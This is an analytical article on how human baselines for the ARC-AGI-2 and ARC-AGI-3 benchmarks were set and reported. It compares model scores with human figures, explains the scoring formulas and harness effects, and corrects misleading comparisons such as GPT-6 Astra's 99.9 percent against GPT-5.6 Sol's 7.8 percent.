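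The 60 percent average was probably the wrong comparison, because it seems to belong to the semi-private tasks. People averaged 66 percent on the public tasks, so Poetiq's system still scored five points lower.

ARC Prize then ran the system on the semi-private set, where it scored 54 percent, down from 61 percent on the public set, Aigazine reported. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) put the cost at about $30 per task. Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model that this version uses, scored 31 percent without Poetiq's software, at $0.81 per task. The software added 23 points and made each task nearly 40 times as expensive.

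GPT-5.2 reached about the same level that month without Poetiq's help. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per task and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent at $15.72 per task, both with two attempts. GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6 percent.

The safest reading is that the best systems in December 2025 were slightly below the average participant, or perhaps level. With 120 tasks, the 95 percent interval around a score of 54 percent runs from about 45 to 63, which includes the human estimates of both 53 and 60 percent. The 53 percent estimate is also the least reliable of the human estimates, because it depends on a doubtful count of testers.

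### "Well beyond human level"

On 23 December 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that GPT-5.2 had exceeded the human baseline, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Surpasses Human Baseline on ARC-AGI-2*. If the baseline was the usual 60 percent, neither of the model's official scores exceeded it. Brockman probably meant a new result from Poetiq, whose software, now running on GPT-5.2, had scored 75 percent on the public set for under $8 per task. In that case, the model and Poetiq's software produced the result together.

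The Decoder described the 75 percent score as "well beyond human level performance". A caption in the same article said the system had passed the 60 percent average "for the first time", although the original November text had already reported that Poetiq had passed it.

Poetiq's new score of 75 percent was nine points above the human average of 66 percent for public tasks. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 67 to 83 percent, so even the lower end is slightly above that average. It would have been accurate to say that Poetiq's system did better than the average participant. But participants' scores varied considerably, and many may well have been above 75 percent.

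Poetiq had also run this test itself. ARC Prize runs the tests on the semi-private sets but can't vouch for scores that developers report on public sets, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

### The date for each human figure

In February 2026, models clearly outscored the average person on hidden tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2 percent, according to the score-tracking sites AI Stats and There's An AI For That. An updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent the same month.

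The last four columns of the table mark each result as above or below four of the human figures.

| Date | System | Score (percent) | Tasks | 53 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0 | Semi-private | Below | Below | Below | Below |
| November 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 | 61 | Public | Above | Above | Below | Below |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | Semi-private | Above | Below | Below | Below |
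| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9 | Semi-private | Below | Below | Below | Below |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2 | Semi-private | Above | Below | Below | Below |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75 | Public | Above | Above | Equal | Below |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | Semi-private | Above | Above | Below | Below |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | About 85 | Semi-private | Above | Above | Above | Below |
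| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4 | Semi-private | Above | Above | Below | Below |
| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | Semi-private | Above | Above | Above | Below |

Among these results, the first semi-private score above 53 percent came in December 2025, and the first scores above 60 and 75 percent came in February 2026. If public tasks are counted, a model first passed 60 percent in November 2025. The choice of human average therefore changes the date when models passed the human score by about three months at most.

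The choice between an average and the 100 percent figure matters far more. After ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the software company IntuitionLabs wrote that all systems still fell short of human-level general intelligence, citing the claim that "humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks". The conclusion may be right for other reasons, but by then Gemini 3 Deep Think was about ten points above the highest human average on ARC-AGI-2.

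A model can at best tie the 100 percent figure, and even a model with an independent 99 percent chance of solving each of the 120 tasks would do so in only about three runs out of ten (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30).

Some models reportedly passed the human score by less than one task. AI Stats gives 60.42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from February 2026, which corresponds to 72.5 of 120 tasks. Under the official criterion, which gives no partial credit, the score would be at most 60.0 percent, the figure usually quoted for people.

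Score trackers can also contain plain errors. AI Stats lists GPT-5 Pro, a model from August 2025, at 73.3 percent, with a note that the number was inferred from GPT-5.4. It also lists o1-mini at 80 percent and dates that model to September 2024, which would mean that a model passed the human score six months before ARC-AGI-2 came out. The stronger o1-pro scored 0.9 percent when ARC Prize tested it at low effort.

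Scores around the human average have become much cheaper to achieve. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists a score of 61.4 percent at $0.04 per task for a Chinese model dated 31 July 2026. Less than eight months earlier, Poetiq's score of 54 percent had cost about 750 times as much per task.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Some of the models' lead may come from training on ARC material. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025. The test presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning the model labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

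ARC Prize worries that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones so closely that training on many public puzzles prepares a model for the hidden tasks, even if the model has never seen them. The foundation believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It doesn't know how many points this adds to scores, or whether companies intend it.

Poetiq's score was seven points lower on the hidden set than on the public set, but that gap can't settle whether its system had memorized answers. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference has a standard error of more than six points, and the two runs may have used different combinations of models. Comparing the two scores also wouldn't reveal whether a system had practised on similar puzzles without memorizing answers, because such practice would raise both scores.

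*ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the semi-private tasks could leak. Leaks can't be the main explanation for high scores, however, because the best offline system scored 91.25 percent in 2026 on private tasks that no commercial model had received. Offline teams can still train their systems on similar puzzles, so their results don't rule out that practice raises scores.

This matters more when the margin is small. Practice would have to account for 30 points of GPT-6.2's score to bring it down to the 66 percent average. GPT-5.2 Pro was little more than one point above the 53 percent estimate in December 2025.

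Even a large lead over the human score does not show that models learn new rules as efficiently as people. The San Diego participants had a short tutorial and 90 minutes, while a model may have trained on every public ARC task and many imitations of them.

GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 percent is evidence about how many puzzles are ambiguous. If 30 of the 120 puzzles had three equally good readings, even a perfect solver would average only about 92 percent. Either few puzzles are that ambiguous, or the model has learned which readings the designers tend to prefer. If few are, bad luck in choosing between readings accounts for only a small part of people's failures.

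### One model against many people

The human panel's 100 percent is a pooled score, and it is easy to calculate what pooling does for a model, because ARC Prize lists which public tasks DeepSeek V4 Flash solved at each of three effort levels. On the first 30 tasks in the list, the results are:

| Way of counting | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three runs | 15.7 of 30 | 52 percent |
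| Best single run | 18 of 30 | 60 percent |
| Solved in at least one run | 21 of 30 | 70 percent |
| Solved in at least two runs | 15 of 30 | 50 percent |

Pooling the runs gave a score ten points higher than the best single run. The gain would have been larger if the runs had failed on different tasks. The runs at high and maximum effort each solved 18 of 30 tasks, and together they solved 21. Two independent runs with the same scores would together solve about 25 on average.

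Applying ARC Prize's two-solver rule to DeepSeek's three runs would leave 15 tasks, and the "DeepSeek panel" would score 100 percent on them. A person who solved 14 of the 15 would then rank below the panel, even if no person or model found any of the tasks difficult.

Different models probably overlap less than three runs of the same one. In December 2025, Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro solved 54 percent of the semi-private tasks and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 52.9 percent. Their pooled score must have been at least 54 percent and could have been as high as 100. If their failures had been independent, it would have been

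1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.529) ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent. By that count, two systems that were each below the 60 percent average would together have passed even the 75 percent figure, two months before Gemini 3 Deep Think did so alone. But comparing their pooled score with the average person would be as unfair to people as the human panel is to a single model.

Poetiq's method of combining runs differs from pooling because its software has to choose two answers to submit, and a correct answer that it discards does not count. The closest human equivalent would be a team that discussed each puzzle and agreed on two answers. ARC Prize's participants all worked alone, so there is no team score to compare with Poetiq's.

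Pooling models' answers on the existing evaluation sets would still not allow a fair comparison with the human panel, because the designers removed more than 300 candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved. Models might have solved some of those tasks, but the benchmark doesn't count them. A fair comparison of pooled human and model answers would need new puzzles, chosen before any person or model had tried them.

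## The human baseline of ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced that people score 100 percent and frontier AI 0.26 percent. The two numbers measure different things. The human score means that at least two people finished each game. The AI score reflects how many levels a model finished and how many moves it needed compared with a fast human player. On the public games, people finished fewer than half of the games they started. Under the current formula for models, the average participant would score between 29 and 64 percent on those games.

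### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees examples of a rule and has to give an answer that follows it. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a few controls, which can include five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help.

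In a game called bp35, for example, the player steers a character left and right. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the game's hidden rules. Gravity can pull the character upward, and clicking on a green support removes it.

Each game has at least six levels, and a player must finish one to reach the next. The first level is easy on purpose. In the game ls20, a program that presses buttons at random completes the first level about once in 355 tries. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

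ARC Prize made 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones for both people and AI. People therefore probably do better on the public games than on the hidden ones.

### The study in San Francisco

The main account of the human tests is ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which Kamradt published on 14 April 2026. It describes a study of 458 members of the public. The technical report gives a figure of 486 people, who played 414 candidate games a total of 2,893 times.

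Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They saw each game only once, though they could restart the level they were on. The organisers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30.

Participants didn't know the games came from ARC Prize or that AI systems would play them too. Kamradt writes that they got the same prompt as the models, which describes the task as playing a game to win and has no instruction to save moves. The $5 bonus also rewarded finishing games quickly, and someone in a hurry may try things out instead of planning. The human move counts are therefore not the lowest that people could manage.

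ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished all of its levels on their first try. Designers revised or dropped the rest. The report excludes sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and it counts a play only if it lasted more than 30 moves. This cutoff leaves out plays that people gave up on early, which makes people look slightly more successful than they were.

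### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves a model makes, *a*, with a human baseline for the same level, *h*. At launch, the formula for a finished level was

level score = min(1, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero, and so do all the levels after it. Later levels count for more in the score for a whole game with *n* levels:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

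S₁ is the score for the first level, S₂ for the second, and so on. The final result is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 moves. A model that also needs 10 gets 100 percent, and one that needs 20 gets 25 percent. A model that needs 100 has an efficiency of 10/100, or 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1 percent. ARC Prize cuts off play in official tests at five times the human number of moves, so it would probably have stopped that model before it finished. A model that finished in 50 moves would get 4 percent.

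ARC Prize squares the efficiency because it considers half credit too generous for a model that needs twice as many moves as a person. It gives early levels less weight because a model can sometimes win them by luck. At launch, the baseline was the number of moves made by the second-most efficient player on each level, which excluded a single exceptional run but kept the standard high.

A low total is hard to interpret because a model can get the same score by finishing a few levels efficiently or more levels inefficiently. Suppose all 55 semi-private games had six levels, so that the weights in each game add up to 21. A model that finished only the first level of three games, each in the baseline number of moves, would score 0.26 percent. A model that finished only the first level of twelve games, each in twice the baseline number of moves, would get the same score.

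### "Humans score 100%"

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI figure matches the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the technical report, which lists a slightly higher 0.37 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The participants could not have averaged 100 percent under the formula. At launch, a player got full marks for a game only by matching or beating the second-most efficient player on every level. Barring ties, no more than two of the ten or so people who tried a game could do that. Everyone else would have scored less, including people who finished every level.

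Like the panel score for ARC-AGI-2, the 100 percent score shows that people can solve the games, and it follows from how ARC Prize selected them. Its advantage over the earlier score is that a person had to finish the entire game alone to count as a solver, while on ARC-AGI-2 a person could count after solving one of a task's test grids.

News coverage turned the figure into a claim about people in general. At launch, The Decoder wrote that "humans solve with ease" the games in the benchmark. Its article *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, published later that spring, reported that people had managed these games without knowing anything about them beforehand, whereas the models stayed under 1 percent. Further down, the article explained, correctly, that at least two people had solved each game.

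### How often people finished a game

ARC Prize released records of 342 plays of the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of those plays, or 42 percent. The average completion rate across the 25 games is 45 percent.

The two percentages differ mainly because of one game, lp85. It was part of a July 2025 preview, so 54 people played it, compared with 10 to 15 for each other game. Only 15 of the 54 finished it. Without lp85, the two methods give 45 and 46 percent, so 45 is the better summary of a typical public game.

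Completion rates varied widely between games. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Fewer than half the players finished in 15 of the 25 public games, which ARC Prize designed to be the easier ones.

The 42 and 45 percent figures can't be compared directly with a model's score, because they count only finished games, while a model gets partial credit for the levels it finishes and loses credit for extra moves. Counting only finished games also leaves out how close other players came. At least ten of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished six or more of its nine levels. Four people finished all ten levels of lf52, and four others got stuck on the last one.

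Many failures came from people giving up. Across all candidate games, the median unsuccessful play lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20-minute mark. Unlimited time might have raised the completion rate, but there is little evidence on how much. Liu's team allowed up to an hour per game in a study where people explained their thinking aloud as they played. The team analysed only the 144 games that its 64 participants finished, so the results don't include a completion rate.

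### The April 2026 revision

Kamradt also announced two changes to the formula in the post, less than three weeks after the launch. The baseline for each level moved from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100 to 115 percent.

The first change was meant to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players could not know the best route at the start, and an early choice could prevent them from finishing in the fewest moves. With such a strict baseline, one unlucky choice could ruin a player's score for the level.

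The "median player" is the median only among people who finished the level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When an even number of people finished, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the less efficient of the two in the middle. Only two of the 14 players finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline comes from the less efficient of them. Matching that baseline means doing better than a typical participant, who never finished the level.

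The second change dealt with players who beat the baseline easily on most levels but did badly on one. Each level's score had been capped at 100 percent, so good results on other levels could not make up for the bad one. The cap is now 115 percent, which a player reaches by using about 7 percent fewer moves than the baseline, and the extra credit can offset a weaker result elsewhere. In a six-level game, a player who scored 115 percent on the first five levels could use about 26 percent more moves than the baseline on the last one and still score 100 percent for the game.

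Under the new cap, a model can score 100 percent without matching the median human efficiency on every level, because extra credit on some levels can offset lower efficiency on others. Kamradt's statement that 100 percent means beating every level at or above that median is therefore not quite accurate. Extra credit cannot make up for unfinished levels, so a model that finishes only four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficiently it plays.

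ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at half a percentage point, for people as well as AI. The effect is small partly because the median and the second-best player are the same person when only two or three people finish a level. This happened on the last level of five public games, and the last level counts most.

Even so, half a point seems surprisingly little for people. If the second-best player on a level needed 10 moves and the median player 15, the median player's score would rise from 44 to 100 percent. For AI, half a point would be a large relative change, nearly tripling a score of 0.26 percent. Kamradt gives only the size of the change, not the average human score before or after it.

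### What the average participant would score

A reader asked for that average on launch day, in a discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News. The reader wanted to know what a program would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen participant in each game, and wrote that it was very hard to put AI scores in context without that number. Chollet took part in the discussion, but nobody answered the question.

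Another post in the discussion quoted an estimate by a critic who writes on X as scaling01. The critic assumed that the median person solves 60 percent of the puzzles and needs 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best player. The score would then be

0.6 × (1 / 1.5)² ≈ 0.267

or 26.7 percent. Both inputs were guesses, and the critic admitted that the 60 percent was "not quite right". The estimate also applies to the launch formula, which was stricter than the current one.

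A firmer answer is possible for the current formula because ARC Prize lists how many levels each of the ten most successful players finished in each public game. A player who matched the baseline on every level they finished would score the weighted share of levels finished. For example, finishing four of six levels would give 10/21, or 48 percent. The table compares this share with the completion rate for several games. Some entries are ranges because the list leaves out players below the top ten.

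| Game | Players who finished | Completion rate | Average weighted share of levels finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| tu93 | 9 of 13 | 69 percent | 71 to 76 percent |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 40 percent | 46 percent |
| lf52 | 4 of 11 | 36 percent | 66 to 67 percent |
| sp80 | 2 of 12 | 17 percent | 34 to 35 percent |
| bp35 | 2 of 14 | 14 percent | 54 to 67 percent |
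| Average of all 25 games | | 45 percent | 59 to 64 percent |

The average participant therefore scores at most 64 percent on the public games. Efficient play can't raise that limit, because a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished.

The median baseline also sets a lower limit on the average human score. At least half of the people who finished a level did so in no more moves than the baseline, so they get full credit for it. Even if the others who finished got no credit, the average score would be half of 59 percent, or about 29 percent. This assumes that ARC Prize took its baselines from the same plays.

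The average's position within that range is less certain. Kamradt gives scores for one game, re86, which five people finished. Four scored 100 percent and the fifth scored 89 percent. If other games were similar, people who finished lost little credit for extra moves, and the average would be near the top of the range.

The study by Liu and colleagues suggests a lower figure. Its participants made 136,876 moves in 144 finished games, or about 950 per game. The official baselines for the 25 public games total 17,135 moves, or about 685 per game, according to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Someone who exceeded the baseline by the same ratio on every level would score 52 percent, even after finishing the whole game. This comparison is rough because participants did not play every game equally often and a few very long plays can raise the average. Liu's team also told participants that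 detailed explanations mattered more than finishing quickly.

### Whether the formula created the gap

A critic on Hacker News listed most of the complaints that people have made about the scoring formula. It compares a model with one of the best players instead of an average one, squares the difference, gives more weight to the hardest levels and stops the model after five times the human number of moves. The people in the study had also signed up to solve puzzles. The critic said that an AI that played at a human level would still score below 100 percent, while the human figure next to it was calculated in a completely different way.

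This last objection is correct and the most serious. A participant of average ability would have scored far below 100 percent, so the launch claim overstated the gap between models and people.

The formula does not necessarily explain the gap. A model that finished a whole game in five times the baseline number of moves would score 4 percent on it, adding about 0.07 points to its average over 55 games. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 percent overall, so it can have finished at most three of the 55 games, or about 5 percent, if the cutoff used the same baseline as the score. People finished 45 percent of the public games on average. The hidden games are harder, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

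Records of later models also suggest that inefficiency was not their only problem. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize reviewed 160 plays by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 percent. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of the rules, took its success as confirmation and never recovered on the second level. A more lenient scoring formula would have given it a little more credit for the first level and still none for the rest.

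The organisers say they want to measure efficiency. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The scoring formula applies Chollet's 2019 standard for a fair comparison by treating finishing a level as the fixed skill and the number of moves as the experience needed to acquire it. A program that wins by trying thousands of moves has not learned the game the way a person does, and in the real world many of those moves would waste time or cause damage.

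ARC Prize had set out the idea in August 2025, in a review of the games' preview. It wanted to know whether a system reached its goal and how efficiently. On Hacker News, Chollet called the formula "pretty standard" because it draws on success weighted by path length, a measure from robot navigation. But that measure doesn't square the efficiency. ARC Prize added the squaring, which is the harshest part of the formula.

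Chollet also defended the choice of players, writing that ARC Prize had hired ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often use experts with doctorates. He considered the second-best player's result "very achievable", since even the best player used many more moves than necessary. This is a good reply to the charge that the baseline was superhuman, but the baseline still isn't typical, because most participants did worse.

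Both sides have a point, and ARC Prize could have met much of the criticism by publishing the share of levels finished alongside the score. Another reader in the discussion complained that a score of 5 percent could mean that a model had solved almost nothing, or that it had solved everything with too many moves. A model that finished every level with about 4.5 times the baseline number of moves would indeed score 5 percent. The share of levels finished would distinguish the two cases, and anyone could compare it with the 59 to 64 percent for people.

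Move counts are also an imperfect measure of learning. Liu's team estimated when players had recognised all the main rules needed for a level. From that point, people still took 95 moves on average to finish, and language models with specially built harnesses took 49. Those moves reflect planning and careful execution more than discovery. A person who understands a game at once but moves carelessly can therefore score lower than a slower learner who plans well.

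### What players see

People saw a coloured picture on a screen, while models in ARC Prize's standard test got the grid as text. Kamradt writes that people and AI "received identical information". A Hacker News reader objected that eyesight is itself a kind of harness, which the test allowed people but not models. Chollet jokingly proposed that robots come to the testing centre and play with a keyboard and mouse.

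Han and colleagues later measured how much the format can affect scores. In ARC Prize's own setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public games with text grids. When they replaced the text with images and left the time and move limits unchanged, it scored 47 percent. With their full harness, which lets a model look back at earlier frames, text worked about as well as images, so models can play from text with enough other help. Without that help, some of the gap between people and models came from how the test presented the games. This part of the gap is separate from the formula, and the April revision did not reduce it.

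ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. By September 2026, it had found that once leading models understood a game, they generally needed no more moves than people, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private set in one of its two official setups.

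## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move. Both scores are probably higher than the average participant would get. The 99.9 percent often appeared next to the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's previous model, which had taken the test in the standard harness.

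### How GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled

The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, set a record of 7.8 percent in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43 percent in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI was still puzzled that a model able to finish the video game Pokémon FireRed did so badly on small puzzle games.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, replaces old history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3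 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Both of those scores come from the 25 public games. The 7.8 percent comes from the semi-private games, as *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports. So the score tripled from 13.3 percent, not from 7.8. Models can score considerably higher on the public games, which are easier. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 percent on them and 1.4 percent on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

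OpenAI's post opens with the 7.8 percent and gives the 13.3 percent only later, which makes the two easy to confuse. The Chinese news site DoNews confused them in *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol，ARC-AGI-3得分提升188%* (2026), an automatically written brief that describes a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 percent as an increase of 188 percent. The increase is 188 percent if measured from 13.3, but about 390 percent from 7.8.

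The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes the sets, ranking Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games above the 30.2 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had nearly tripled Sol's semi-private score, as they did its public score, Sol would have reached about 22 percent, still behind Opus 5.

OpenAI also used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. This is near the middle of the 29 to 64 percent range implied by ARC Prize's lists of finished levels. Sol scored below that average with either harness, but the two settings reduced its deficit from about 35 points to 10, so most of the apparent gap on these games came from the test conditions.

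### What the model keeps between moves

ARC Prize now reports results from two official harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls "Standard" and "Provider Adapter". Going by the descriptions from ARC Prize and OpenAI, a turn in the standard harness works roughly like this:

1. The model receives the current grid as text, along with the recent moves and its own notes.
2. It reasons privately about what the game's rules might be and what to try.
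3. It chooses a move and writes down whatever it wants to keep.
4. The harness carries the notes forward and discards the private reasoning.

The 175,000-character limit that OpenAI described in July is tight for these games. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so no more than 42 grids fit. ARC Prize's human baseline for a public game averages about 685 moves. The model's first moves therefore fall outside the limit long before a typical successful player would have finished, and the model has to rely on what it wrote down about them.

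The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns available. If the model decided on move 10 that a blue tile opens a door, it can use that reasoning on move 11 without having written a note. When the conversation grows too long, compaction condenses the older part instead of deleting it. ARC Prize calls the stored reasoning "opaque" because the foundation can't read it.

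A model's score in the standard harness therefore depends partly on how well it takes notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. In one game, Astra recorded the turn, its character's position, what the character was carrying and which way it faced in one short line. In another, it listed the coordinates of each control, then wrote a sequence of planned changes in a shorthand it had invented. These notes probably helped Astra do much better than Sol even without access to its earlier reasoning.

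### Scores and costs at each effort level

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The table gives its scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 percent | $26,098 | 98.6 percent | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | $37,317 | 98.4 percent | $18,147 |
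| High | 54.8 percent | $40,705 | 99.9 percent | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | $48,090 | 98.4 percent | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 percent | $38,166 | 98.0 percent | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 percent | $49,791 | 96.7 percent | $23,457 |

The 99.9 percent is the best of six results, but they average 98.3 percent, so reporting the best one makes little difference. Astra's Provider Adapter score is much the same at any effort level. Its score in the standard harness varies by up to 45 points with effort level, so it should be quoted with the level used.

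With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one. This would be surprising if retained reasoning explained the whole gain, because a model with reasoning turned off should have little reasoning to retain. Access to a longer history of the game may account for much of the gain, but the harness changes both settings at once, so these results can't separate their effects.

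More reasoning also made the Provider Adapter runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns. Using the Provider Adapter instead of the other harness saved more. In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, counting public and semi-private games, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens.

Astra was still much more expensive than a person. If the 99.9 percent run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The foundation also estimated that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but that is a poor comparison with the model's price, which also has to cover chips and staff.

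Astra's best run scored 99.95 percent before rounding, so it must have finished every level and lost only a little credit for extra moves. Across the 55 games, the missing 0.05 percent adds up to less than three percent of one game's score. Failing only the last level of a ten-level game would have taken away about 18 percent of that game's score, because later levels count for more.

### "99.9 against 7.8"

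The table in OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9 percent for Astra, 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI got Astra's score using its own harness with two settings changed. The footnote doesn't mention that Sol was tested without those settings, even though OpenAI had five weeks earlier published a post about their effect on Sol.

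The technology site The Next Web (TNW) says the comparison of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent spread widely. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the comparison without mentioning the harness. A follow-up article had described human parity on the same basis. TNW now gives the fair comparison as 62.7 against 7.8 percent, since both scores come from the standard harness.

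Moving from Sol to Astra in the standard harness accounts for 55 points of the roughly 92-point jump, and then changing Astra's harness adds another 37. If Sol had changed harness first, the harness would add about 15 points and the better model about 77, based on the rough estimate of 22 percent for Sol with the new settings.

By either calculation, most of the improvement came from the model, so TNW's headline overcorrects. The same two settings had raised Sol's score to only 38.3 percent, and on easier games. The harness made a large difference to Astra's score, but it could not have produced 99.9 percent with Sol.

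Several writers reported both of Astra's scores from the start. Willison quoted OpenAI's 99.9 percent on launch day and added that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the default harness. R&D World led with the lower score. ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave "63%" first, then "99% via a new provider adapter harness".

However, ARC Prize repeats the mismatch on its results page, which lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, 99.95 percent for GPT-6 and 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6. Readers who compare the two will see the same inflated jump as in OpenAI's table.

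Astra's reported scores varied in the first days. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6 percent, while the published version gave 99.99 percent. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best run. Chollet wrote in a post that the standard score was 66 percent, but the published figure is 62.7 percent.

### Fewer moves than the median person

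OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had passed "our human action-efficiency baseline on 96% of levels" and had effectively reached human parity. On average, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the baseline.

These figures come from the run that scored 98.6 percent, which used the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. They don't describe the 62.7 percent run or, strictly speaking, the 99.9 percent run. An article that puts "62.7 percent" and "fewer moves than people on 96 percent of levels" in one sentence is combining two tests. R&D World avoided this by naming the harness and effort level and specifying that the 96 percent covers levels Astra completed.

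ARC Prize's brief announcement said that Astra surpassed "human performance" on 96 percent of levels, without explaining that this meant using fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. Because that baseline leaves out everyone who didn't finish, the 96 percent probably understates how often Astra would beat a randomly chosen participant. The best players may have needed far fewer moves than the median, so the figure doesn't show how Astra compares with them.

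The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced another error by changing Kamradt's "our" human baseline to a baseline set by OpenAI. A Japanese reader would think the company had chosen the human standard for its own model, when ARC Prize had chosen it months before.

There is no comparable share of levels for the standard run, but its total score can be compared with OpenAI's estimate for people. Astra's 62.7 percent is about 15 points above the 48 percent estimated for the average tester, who would probably score lower on the harder games Astra played. With 55 games, Astra's score could have a standard error of six or seven points, which is too small to put it below the average tester's unless the estimate for people is far too low. So Astra very likely played better than the average tester even in the standard harness.

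### Which harness is fair to compare with people

People playing these games remember what they tried and why. In the standard harness, a model keeps its notes and some record of its moves but loses the reasoning behind them. A person tested the same way would forget every thought after each key press and have to rely on written notes. ARC Prize's human participants had no such restriction, so they played under conditions closer to those of the Provider Adapter.

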